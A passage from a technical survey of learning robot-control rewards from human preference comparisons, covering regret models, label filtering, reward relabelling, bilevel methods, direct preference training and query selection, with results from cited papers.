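The standard formula leaves out where a clip starts and ends. In the grid world, where the agent loses a point per step, suppose two clips both start five steps from the goal. In the first, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second, two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, though nearly anyone would choose the first.

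Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how much worse the agent did than it could have done. If V*(s) is the best return achievable from state s, the regret of a clip in a task without chance events is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

The clip towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the clip away from it has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With lower regret preferred, the same logistic formula gives the first clip a probability of 0.98. In tasks with chance events, regret depends on the decision rather than on luck, so buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one count as equally bad.

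The evidence from people comes from 1,812 comparisons by 50 crowd workers in the delivery game.

| Model of choice | Average loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Start value, summed reward and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 |

Regret fits better, but none of the models fits well. A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. The fitted weights show that people counted the value of the end state almost as much as the rewards along the way, but corrected only about half as much for the value of the start state, so they gave an agent some credit for starting in a good position. Allowing for random answers, as the 2017 team did, did not improve any of the losses, though these tests fitted only a few parameters to a known reward,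 which left little room for overfitting.

With between 18 and about 90 human comparisons, regret also produced near-optimal policies more often than summed reward did. With 181 or more, both always produced near-optimal policies, provided the data included the clips that ended early.

Computing V* is difficult because it requires solving the task for every candidate reward while the reward model is still learning. Knox and colleagues could approximate it in a 10-by-10 grid with 70 policies prepared in advance, but this shortcut is not available for a robot with dozens of joints. *SP3O* also objects that regret requires people to know, or be able to estimate, how good each action is compared with the best one. The delivery players had learned the rules and passed a test on them, but a contractor with two sentences of instructions may not recognise the best move for a simulated ant.

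Fitting a summed-reward model to preferences based on regret may do less harm than it seems. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case, in which the model learns each action's advantage. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so an agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step would behave optimally if the fit were exact. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, fitting summed reward to regret-based labels also worked better than fitting regret to labels based on summed reward. Summed reward is therefore a reasonable default, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the regret model, acknowledge that summed reward remains appealing for its simplicity.

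The choice is easier to get right for simulated teachers. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, as long as nothing is random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated labellers compare whole trajectories to avoid relying on summed reward over short clips, although this makes it harder to assign credit to individual steps.

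### Rewards that depend on history

A reward computed from the current observation can't tell a robot's first somersault from its second. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop this restriction. In their model, the reward at each step depends on everything in the clip so far, and each step also gets an importance weight that depends on the whole clip:

$$R(A) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t)$$

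The weights allow a few striking moments to determine the result of a comparison. The rest of the method, including the logistic formula and the loss, is unchanged.

The researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per task themselves and trained policies on fixed sets of stored experience. The table shows average scores over four data sets per group. The first two rows use a scale where an expert scores 100, and the third shows the percentage of successful attempts.

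| | True reward | Standard model | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Running and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The maze result is impressive, but the gain on running and hopping comes mostly from one Hopper data set, and the gain on the robot arm is small. The recurrent network also uses history, but it weights all steps equally and did little better than the standard model in the mazes, so memory alone doesn't explain the improvement. The importance weights may explain it, although the transformer differs from the recurrent network in other ways too. Oddly, Kim and colleagues use these weights only to fit the comparisons. They then train the policy on the unweighted rewards, so it maximises a slightly different quantity from the one that predicted people's choices.

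A Hopper trained this way on 300 human comparisons learned to somersault twice in each jump, which it did not learn with the standard model. The labels for both this result and the table came from experts who knew the tasks and the method. The benchmark policies learned from stored data, so their results don't show how well a history-dependent reward works when a policy can explore and exploit the reward's errors.

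In the same experiments, the standard model did well on some easy tasks with labels from simulated teachers but much worse with human labels, and the two kinds of labels often differed. Comparing reward models using only simulated labels can therefore make the standard model look better than it would with human labels.

### Wrong and conflicting labels

RIME keeps the standard formula and tries to remove bad labels. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained model is probably wrong. At each update, RIME trains on labels to which the model gives a high enough probability and ignores most of the others. If the model gave the recorded choice a probability below one in a thousand, RIME trains on the reversed label. The threshold for keeping labels starts out lenient, because the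 model can also give correct labels a low probability when the behaviour is new.

In simulations with 30% of labels reversed, a walker trained with RIME scored 741, against 431 for PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. In a button-pressing task, RIME raised the success rate from 22% to 80%. Just dropping the most surprising labels achieved 74%, so RIME's more elaborate method added little on that task. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards 95% confidence instead of 100%, hardly helped, because a label that contradicts the model still affects it almost as much as it would without smoothing. The 2017 allowance for random answers works differently, so this result isn't evidence against it.

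In a small human test, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for Hopper's backflip after being told only the goal. Cheng and colleagues report an error rate of nearly 40%, yet the robot still learned to do repeated backflips. However, they counted any disagreement with the hand-written backflip formula as an error. In 2017, that formula had produced less elegant flips than human judgement did, so some of the labels counted as errors may have been reasonable preferences for better flips.

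Filtering also carries a risk that these tests don't measure. When a policy discovers behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, the labels that could correct the model contradict its predictions, so a filter may drop or even reverse them. Anyone using a filter should check a sample of the rejected pairs, especially after the policy's behaviour has changed. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that human mistakes depend on what the clips show, such as whether two trajectories look alike, whereas the main RIME simulations reversed labels at random.

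Human labels sometimes contradict the true reward too often for carelessness to explain it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports contradiction rates of 60% and 55% in two data sets where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The paper treats this as noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time, so the labellers were more likely judging something that the reward doesn't measure. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) raises another possibility, that crowd-sourced labels reflect several preferences at once.

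When labellers' preferences differ, a single reward model can only average them. *PrefMoE* (2026) instead combines several expert networks that can each learn a different pattern of preference, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* sorts labellers into groups and fits a reward to each. Someone then has to decide which group's reward the policy should maximise.

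## Training the policy while its reward keeps changing

Each time the reward model trains on new comparisons, it scores the same behaviour differently, so the policy's objective changes partway through training. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a reward that stays the same for a given step. The loop therefore needs an algorithm that still works when the reward changes.

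### Why old rewards mislead

Most of these algorithms train a second network alongside the policy. This network, called the critic, estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given situation. For each step, the critic trains towards a target made up of the reward for that step and the critic's own discounted estimate of what follows:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the estimated return from there.

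Suppose a simulated walker lunges forward and the reward model scores the lunge 1.0. People then compare lunging with steady walking and prefer the latter, and the refitted model scores the same lunge −0.5. A critic that keeps using the stored score has a target 1.5 too high. If the stored experience also includes lunges scored after the refit, the critic will settle between the two scores.

These errors accumulate because V(s′) comes from the same critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error of 1.5 on every later step would put the estimated return off by 1.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 150. In fixed-length episodes, an equal error on every step would do no harm. But a refit raises the scores of some behaviours and lowers those of others, so old rewards can lead the critic to rank actions wrongly.

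### Learning only from fresh experience

Christiano and colleagues avoided stored rewards by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from experience the current policy has just produced. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari, and for the robotics tasks they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Every reward used in training therefore comes from a recent version of the reward model. The critic's estimates still reflect older rewards for a while, even though its training data no longer contain them.

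A changing reward also makes exploration harder. A policy's choices usually become less random as it learns, and TRPO relies on its limited updates to prevent this from happening too soon. If the reward changes later, the policy may already have stopped trying the behaviour that the new reward favours. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, which is extra reward for choosing actions more randomly. They left all other settings of both algorithms at values known to work with ordinary rewards.

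On-policy algorithms have the drawback of needing new experience for every update. In simulation this takes computing time, and on a real robot it takes hours of operation and causes wear. Lee and colleagues argue that it also requires more labels, because people have to supervise a longer learning process.

### Relabelling old experience

Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it many times. Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE makes this possible by recomputing the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. It works as follows:

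1. **Explore without labels.** For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
2. **Collect comparisons.** At regular intervals, a program shows the labeller a batch of clip pairs.
3. **Refit the reward model.** An ensemble of three networks trains on all the comparisons so far.
4. **Relabel.** The new reward model scores every step in the replay buffer, and these scores replace the old ones.
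5. **Train the policy.** The agent acts, stores its experience and learns from random samples of the buffer until the next batch of comparisons is due. Then the process returns to step 2.

The exploration reward for a state s is the logarithm of its distance to the k-th nearest state in the buffer:

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

A robot receives little reward for lying on the floor in a familiar position and more for getting into an unusual posture. The program divides this reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps the reward's scale steady as the buffer fills. In the first comparisons, labellers then see more varied and coherent behaviour than the random twitching that labellers judged in 2017. However, a robot can also earn this reward without making progress, for example by falling over in many unusual ways.

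In step 5, PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that maximises reward plus randomness. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates while keeping some variety. A parameter called the temperature, α, sets how much the variety is worth:

$$V(s') = Q(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')$$

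Here π(a′ | s′) is the policy's probability of taking action a′ in state s′. Unlikely actions get a larger bonus, so the policy does not settle on one action too soon.

Relabelling requires only one pass of the buffer through the reward model, with no new experience or human answers. It also replaces the exploration rewards from step 1, so the policy can learn the real task from experience gathered before anyone had given a label. An on-policy learner can start from the policy trained during exploration but has to discard the experience.

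Relabelling doesn't immediately correct the critic, whose weights still reflect the old scores, so a jump in its error after a refit is normal. If the error is still high when the next batch of comparisons arrives, the refits may be too frequent for the critic to adjust. Relabelling must also cover any stored quantity calculated from rewards, such as a return over several steps.

#### What the tests found

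Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated locomotion tasks: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker. A simulated teacher answered the queries without mistakes, and each curve averaged ten runs. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm, but with the same number of queries it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. It is fair to compare each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward, because SAC and PPO learn at different speeds even with a fixed reward.

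PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. These results show that off-policy learning can work even when the reward keeps changing. They don't show how well PEBBLE tolerates mistaken labels, which the section on measuring progress covers.

Lee and colleagues separated the effects of relabelling and exploration by training the four-legged walker with 1,400 queries while leaving out parts of the method. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made learning faster and raised the final return further. The results are learning curves for a single task, so they are weak evidence of how large either gain would be elsewhere. Exploration on its own also helped the on-policy method on both walkers, though not on the cheetah. For anyone using a replay buffer, relabelling is the safer choice, because without it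 the critic trains on rewards known to be out of date.

In a test with human labels, the two-legged walker learned to walk on both legs after 200 queries. When trained on the benchmark's own reward, it had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. Other agents learned to swing a pole (50 queries), wave a front leg (200) and do a backflip (50). The 2017 team had used 900 comparisons for its backflip, but the two experiments were not a controlled comparison. The researchers gave all the labels themselves, and the evidence is again video.

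### Updating the reward model and policy together

In PEBBLE, the policy adapts to the reward model, but the reward model trains only on the comparisons. Many reward functions can fit a small set of comparisons equally well, and some are harder for the critic to learn from. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) therefore also adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic predicts people's choices.

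They put the critic's estimates into the logistic formula in place of the summed rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{Q(s_A,\, a_A)}}{e^{Q(s_A,\, a_A)} + e^{Q(s_B,\, a_B)}}$$

Every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, a copy of the critic takes one training step using the current reward model. The program checks how well the copy's estimates for the first state and action in each clip predict the stored comparisons. It then works out how a small change to each reward would have improved those predictions, and uses the result to update the reward model. The real critic and policy train on the new rewards. The program also keeps fitting the reward model to the comparisons in the ordinary way.

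With few labels, this worked better than PEBBLE on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. The budgets ranged from 100 comparisons for the two-legged walker and the cheetah to 10,000 for hammering. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of labels between 100 and 2,000 on two tasks, the advantage shrank as labels became more plentiful. They also measured the critic's mean squared error against the true values:

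| | PEBBLE | With the extra reward update | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Opening a door | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

The differences are small compared with the spread across ten runs, so they are weak evidence that a more accurate critic explains the better performance.

The formula also relies on a value that differs from what labellers judge. Q(s, a) estimates the return if the current policy takes over after the first action and continues to the end of the episode, whereas a labeller judges what the agent did in the clip, which may come from a much older policy. If two clips start with the same state and action but only one ends in a fall, the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. Because the critic is only a rough guide to people's choices, it makes sense that the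 method also keeps the ordinary loss.

#### Allowing for the effect on future clips

Ordinary fitting treats the stored comparisons as fixed, even though the next policy will produce different clips. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, instead write the loop as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward function. The outer problem looks for the reward function that best predicts preferences between clips *from that policy*:

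$$\max_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{A,B \sim \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\big[\log P_\nu(\text{label})\big], \qquad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_\theta J(\theta, \nu)$$

The weights of the reward model are ν, those of the policy are θ, and J is the learned return. When ν changes, the outer objective changes in two ways: the model makes different predictions about the same clips, and the policy produces different clips. Ordinary fitting ignores the second effect. Calculating it requires knowing how the best policy shifts with the reward:

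$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\nu} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\nu\,\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix in brackets, called the Hessian, has one entry for each pair of policy weights. For a policy with 100,000 weights, it would have 10 billion entries, so the exact calculation is impractical for large networks.

On the two-legged walker and two robot-arm tasks, the resulting algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples (apparently environment steps, not labels) than existing methods. In one example, after 500,000 steps, it had learned to open a door while PEBBLE's agent was stuck. The results are averages over five runs with simulated teachers, some of whose answers were mistaken or short-sighted.

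Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, assuming exact access to the derivatives and a single best policy for each reward function. The proof concerns the outer objective, which measures how well the reward model predicts choices, not how good the clips are. In principle, a reward function could therefore score well by leading the policy to produce pairs that are easy to rank. The trained policies earned high true returns, so this did not ruin the reported experiments, but the proof doesn't rule out the problem.

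Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, remove the need for the Hessian. They use the entropy term that SAC also has. With that term, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Q* is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. To learn how the policy responds to the reward, the algorithm can estimate how each reward weight affects Q*. It does this much as it would train a critic, but with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward itself. The gradient has one component for every weight in the reward model, so the algorithm still has to estimate that many quantities.

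Saxena and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows as ε⁻², ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with ε⁻³ for the best earlier method. ε measures how close the reward model is to a point where small changes no longer improve the outer objective. Making ε ten times smaller would multiply the bound by about 100 instead of 1,000. The proof no longer assumes a single best policy, but it still needs conditions on the inner problem that are hard to check for a neural network, and a policy network with limited capacity leaves some error. The bound also doesn't show how much better a robot would perform.

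For a first attempt, PEBBLE with relabelling is simpler and easier to debug. The extra update from *Meta-Reward-Net* may be worth trying when labels are very scarce. The added complexity of the bilevel methods won't be easy to justify until they have been tested with people.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

A policy can also learn directly from comparisons, which removes the changing reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which the probability of choosing one clip over the other depends on the difference between the two clips' summed advantages. The advantage A*(s, a) compares taking action a in state s with acting optimally.

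The known form of the best policy makes it possible to replace these advantages. Once the entropy term is included, the advantage is α times the logarithm of the action's probability under the best policy:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model and using the policy being trained, π, in place of the unknown best policy gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L(A) - L(B))}}, \qquad L(A) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

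Training minimises −log P for the choices people made, which in effect makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips.

Suppose each clip has two steps, with α and γ both set to 1. The policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the actions in the preferred clip, which multiply to 0.20. It assigns 0.2 and 0.1 to those in the rejected clip, which multiply to 0.02. The predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 0.91.

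Training this way avoids the costly calculation of regret. It also removes the undetermined constant, because action probabilities have to add up to one.

But many different policies can fit a limited set of comparisons equally well. Halving all four probabilities in the example changes the products to 0.05 and 0.005 but leaves the prediction at 0.91. The probability removed from those actions must go to others, which may not appear anywhere in the data. Hejna and colleagues counter this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number between 0 and 1. Making all the recorded actions more likely then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy closer to behaviour in the data.

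#### How well the direct method works

Hejna and colleagues compared this direct method with one that learns a reward model and then trains a policy on stored experience. They used six Meta-World tasks, with clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. Given 10,000 comparisons and measurements of the robot's state, the direct method did better on five tasks. Given images, the two methods performed similarly on most tasks, but the direct method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

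The direct method had a larger advantage when the labels covered every possible pair of clips. 2,500 clips make about 3.1 million pairs, so a person would have to rank the whole collection to provide the same information. The simulated labels also came from an estimate of regret, which the method assumes people use. Hejna and colleagues point out that such labels should help the reward-based method too, but human labels are a better test of the assumption.

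For that test, they used the human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*, with 100 or 500 comparisons per data set. The scores are on a scale where an expert gets 100:

| | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
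| Hopper, medium and expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Results were mixed, with a large gain on one Hopper data set and a large loss on one Walker data set. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the Walker data set followed rules that don't match the regret model. Because they had so few labels, they also had to change the method, first training a separate model to predict preferences between whole clips and then using it to label many more pairs. The experiment therefore removed the step-by-step reward model but still needed a learned model of preferences.

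Direct training is attractive for large policies that have already learned from demonstrations. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) favour it because reward modelling adds another stage to optimise. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, they use the same loss to improve diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and the related flow-matching policies. Their version replaces each action's probability with its ratio to the probability under the original policy, so the loss measures changes from that policy. The labels in their experiments come from a program that measures progress against expert demonstrations, so the results don't test the method on human preferences.

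#### Judging whole clips

*PAWS* takes a different approach. It has no separate reward model, but it does learn an advantage function from the comparisons. As with a summed reward, the labels constrain only the total for each clip. If a five-step clip has a total advantage of 5, each step could score 1, or one step could score 5 and the others 0. Most methods then train the policy on these uncertain step scores, and PEBBLE does the same with its rewards. *PAWS* uses the total instead, imitating every action in a clip with the same weight:

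$$w(A) = e^{A_{\text{total}}/\lambda}$$

A small λ concentrates learning on a few clips with high totals, and a large λ makes the method close to ordinary imitation. On the robot-arm tasks, the researchers set λ so that the weights were about as concentrated as if 10% of the clips had equal weight and the rest had none.

Average success on ten Meta-World tasks, with simulated labels and ten runs per task, was as follows:

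| Training method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 46% | 57% |
| Direct method of Hejna and colleagues | 43% | 68% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| Advantage weights for single steps | 40–44% | 63–67% |
| Advantage weights for whole clips | 51–52% | 78% |

The ranges cover two network designs. The last two rows use the same kind of advantage function, so the difference between them supports the argument about uncertain step scores. But with 50 comparisons, whole-clip weighting was barely better than Preference Transformer, and the direct method did worse than ordinary imitation.

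In one test, ten human labellers each compared 50 pairs per task. Whole-clip weighting succeeded at opening a door 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary imitation and 56% for the direct method. It succeeded at pressing a button 56% to 57% of the time, only slightly more than Preference Transformer's 55%.

Two features of these experiments probably make the results look better than they would in practice. First, the clips came from four policies of different quality, so good and bad actions seldom appeared in the same clip. *PAWS* acknowledges that whole-clip weights work less well when a clip contains both. Second, the success rates are the best that each method reached during training, after averaging over neighbouring checkpoints. Hejna and colleagues report their main results in a similar way. A project without a true reward would have no such measure for deciding when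 to stop training.

#### What is lost without a reward model

A reward model can score experience that nobody has labelled. The 2017 backflip policy trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience, and people saw at most 45 minutes of it. A direct method could have imitated the rest, but without any way to distinguish the good parts. The policy's own probabilities are a poor substitute for a reward model because they measure how likely the policy is to take an action, not whether an unfamiliar action would be an improvement.

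An advantage function like the one in *PAWS* could score new clips, but advantages depend on how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action. If the robot becomes heavier, a different action may be best even though the goal is the same. A reward model that has learned to score steady forward movement highly may still apply, and the policy can train on it again.

Both papers test training on a fixed set of clips and leave continued learning from new comparisons to future work. Direct methods are therefore most useful when a project already has varied behaviour data and a policy worth improving. If the agent still has to discover how to do the task, a reward model lets it learn from its own attempts between batches of labels.

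## Choosing which clips to compare and how long to keep asking

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every comparison before training started, which would mean nobody had to be on call while the agent learned. They used about as many simulated labels as in their ordinary runs, but the results were poor. In Pong, where a player scores by hitting the ball past the opponent, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

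As the policy trains, it moves to states the labels never covered. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so its clips probably show many lost points and very few won ones. The reward model can learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad. The policy then stops missing and spends its time in long rallies, which hardly appear in the labelled clips, so the reward model has had little chance to learn that winning the point is better than playing on. A few comparisons between a winning shot and a continuing rally might fix the problem, but only a policy that can already rally will produce those clips.

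### When a fixed set of comparisons is enough

Recent work on offline preference learning seems to contradict the Pong result. In the setting that *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* defines, the agent has a fixed set of stored trajectories without rewards, people have compared some segments from them, and the agent can't interact further with the environment. Methods for this setting often do well with few labels.

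The two results are compatible, because in Pong only the labels were fixed. The agent kept gathering new experience, and the labels used to train the reward model covered less and less of what the agent was doing. In offline learning the experience is fixed too, and the training algorithm usually discourages actions that the data don't contain, so the policy has less opportunity to adopt behaviour that nobody has judged.

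This only works if the stored data contain the right behaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, measure how well the data cover a policy with a coefficient that is never larger than

$$\max_{s,a} \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here ν(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is how often that happens in the data. If a good policy spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio ν/μ is 10. If the pair never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite, and any guarantee must depend on the model generalising from similar situations.

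Yang and colleagues report strong results on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries. Ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so most of the information about how to move the arm must come from the stored trajectories. The answers mainly help identify which behaviour already in the data is the desired one.

A reward model trained on few labels can still be bad. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found this on two tasks with a simulated walker, where the predicted rewards bunched in the middle of the range and missed the structure of the true reward. To avoid this, the paper's method first learns a compact description of long-run behaviour from the unlabelled data. It then uses the comparisons to fit a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, although the full method also fine-tunes the description.

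In PrefO2O, by Wang and colleagues, people label a fixed set of pairs from other tasks. On the new task, a program keeps drawing pairs from the current policy's trajectories and labels them by matching them to the human-labelled ones. The reward model still receives comparisons of new behaviour after people stop answering, so PrefO2O's results are not evidence that old clips are enough.

A fixed set of comparisons makes sense when a team already has trajectories about as good as the behaviour it wants and trains the policy to stay close to them. If the agent has to discover the behaviour, or will keep training in the environment after offline training, the team will probably need to ask for more comparisons.

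### Rules for choosing a pair

A run of 50 million steps contains two million clips of 25 steps, and about two trillion possible pairs. Labellers will see a few thousand of them. The main rules for choosing which ones are:

| Rule | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|
| Uniform | None, since it draws pairs at random |
| Ensemble disagreement | Pairs on which several reward models make different predictions |
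| Entropy | Pairs on which one reward model is close to 50–50 |
| Coverage | Pairs unlike the others in the batch |
| Value of information | Pairs whose answers would most improve the policy |
| Nearness to the policy | Pairs of clips from the agent's latest trajectories |

To find pairs on which their reward models disagreed, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many random pairs as they needed, had each of three models predict the labeller's choice, and kept the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. Suppose the models put the probability that the labeller prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.5 each for another. The variance is 0.11 for the first pair and zero for the second, so the program sends the first to the labeller, whose answer will show that at least one model was badly wrong.

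Entropy needs only one model. For a predicted probability P it is

$$H(P) = -P \ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P)$$

The entropy is largest, at 0.69, when P is 0.5, and falls to 0.33 when P is 0.9. The second model in the example gives 0.5 for both pairs, so its entropy can't distinguish a pair on which the models' predictions differ from one for which every model gives 0.5.

Toss-ups are often useless as questions. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, point out that two nearly identical trajectories always get a prediction close to 0.5, however good the model is. A rule that only looks for uncertainty will therefore favour pairs that a person can't tell apart. Their score multiplies uncertainty by a measure of difference:

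$$\text{score} = \big(0.5 - |P - 0.5|\big) \times \big(D_{\text{labelled}} + D_{\text{pair}}\big)$$

D_labelled is the distance from the candidate pair to the most similar labelled pair, and D_pair is the distance between the two trajectories in the candidate pair. D_pair is unusual because most active learning methods ask about single examples, so they don't need to check whether the two items in a query differ.

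Selecting for coverage spreads the chosen pairs out so that every candidate has a fairly similar pair in the batch, without using the reward model. This avoids asking the same question twice, but it may collect answers about differences that don't matter to anyone.

All of these rules are meant to approximate the value of information, which Lee and colleagues define in the PEBBLE paper as the improvement in the agent that results from training on the updated reward model. By this definition, a query has no value if every possible answer leads to the same policy. Calculating the value exactly is infeasible because it requires averaging over all the trajectories that the updated policy might produce. Even a rough estimate would require refitting the reward model and retraining the policy for each possible answer to each candidate pair. Choosing one query from 100 candidates, with two possible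 answers each, would take 200 training runs.

### What happened when researchers compared the rules

The evidence for choosing clips by disagreement rather than at random is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that it impaired performance on some tasks. A year later, it did no better than random choice in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

Results were better with PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement and choosing them by entropy both beat uniform sampling on the four-legged walker. Neither method improved on uniform sampling for the two-legged walker or the running cheetah, which are easier tasks.

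Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) then ran a larger test on the four-legged walker in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning. With budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs per setting, disagreement and entropy again did best. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Surprisingly, when the simulated teacher could declare ties, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules, yet their agents still earned higher returns. The reward model evidently learned something from close comparisons, at least when the teacher marked them as ties.

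People make most of their mistakes when comparing nearly equal clips, whereas a simulated teacher can compare them precisely. The successes on the four-legged walker all came from simulated teachers, so the uncertainty rules would probably work less well with people.

The uncertainty estimate is also rough. Three networks trained on overlapping samples of a few hundred comparisons can make similar but wrong predictions, particularly about behaviour missing from their training data. Christiano and colleagues called the variance a crude approximation.

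### Asking about what the agent does now

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation for the disappointing results. A query can improve the reward model overall without helping the agent. For example, an answer about a very different behaviour won't help a robot that is learning to grasp blocks.

They demonstrated this with an agent that had to cross a square by the most direct route. Uniform and disagreement sampling from PEBBLE's whole replay buffer both mostly picked clips from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited, so the answers made the reward model more accurate in places that didn't matter.

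The QPA method draws clips at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and needs no ensemble. It also trains the critic on batches in which half of the experience is recent, so that the critic learns most about the region covered by recent labels. On six locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each and a perfect simulated teacher, QPA learned more from the same number of queries than PEBBLE with disagreement sampling.

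Some of that advantage comes from QPA's larger training set, which it creates by cutting several shorter pairs out of every labelled pair. But when Hu and colleagues added QPA's parts one at a time, choosing recent clips helped by itself, and combining it with recent experience for the critic was essential to the full result.

Hu and colleagues tested whether asking only about recent behaviour makes the reward model miss better behaviour elsewhere. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, performance on locomotion tasks got worse. Old clips show something better than the current policy only by luck. I would expect a few older clips to be worth the queries they use in a task where the agent occasionally stumbles on a rare success and then loses it again, but we can't tell from these tasks.

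However, misalignment can't explain every earlier failure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods avoid the problem automatically, and the 2017 experiments used them. Ibarz and colleagues likewise drew their clips from each training round's trajectories. Disagreement sampling gave disappointing results in both cases even though the clips were recent.

Random pairs of clips from recent trajectories are a good default for a first attempt. Selecting them takes no extra computation, and the labeller judges the agent's current mistakes. A project that already trains an ensemble of reward models can choose the recent pairs on which the models' predictions differ most, but it should check how often labellers answer "can't tell" on those pairs before relying on this method.

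### Spreading the labels over training

The reward model needs labels both early and late in training. For the robotics tasks, after the initial quarter of the labels from the untrained policy, Christiano and colleagues asked for more at a falling rate. After T steps of training, the rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

It halves by step 2 million and falls to a quarter by step 6 million. With a budget of 700 labels, 175 come from the untrained policy and 525 remain. If training lasts 14 million steps, the schedule works out neatly:

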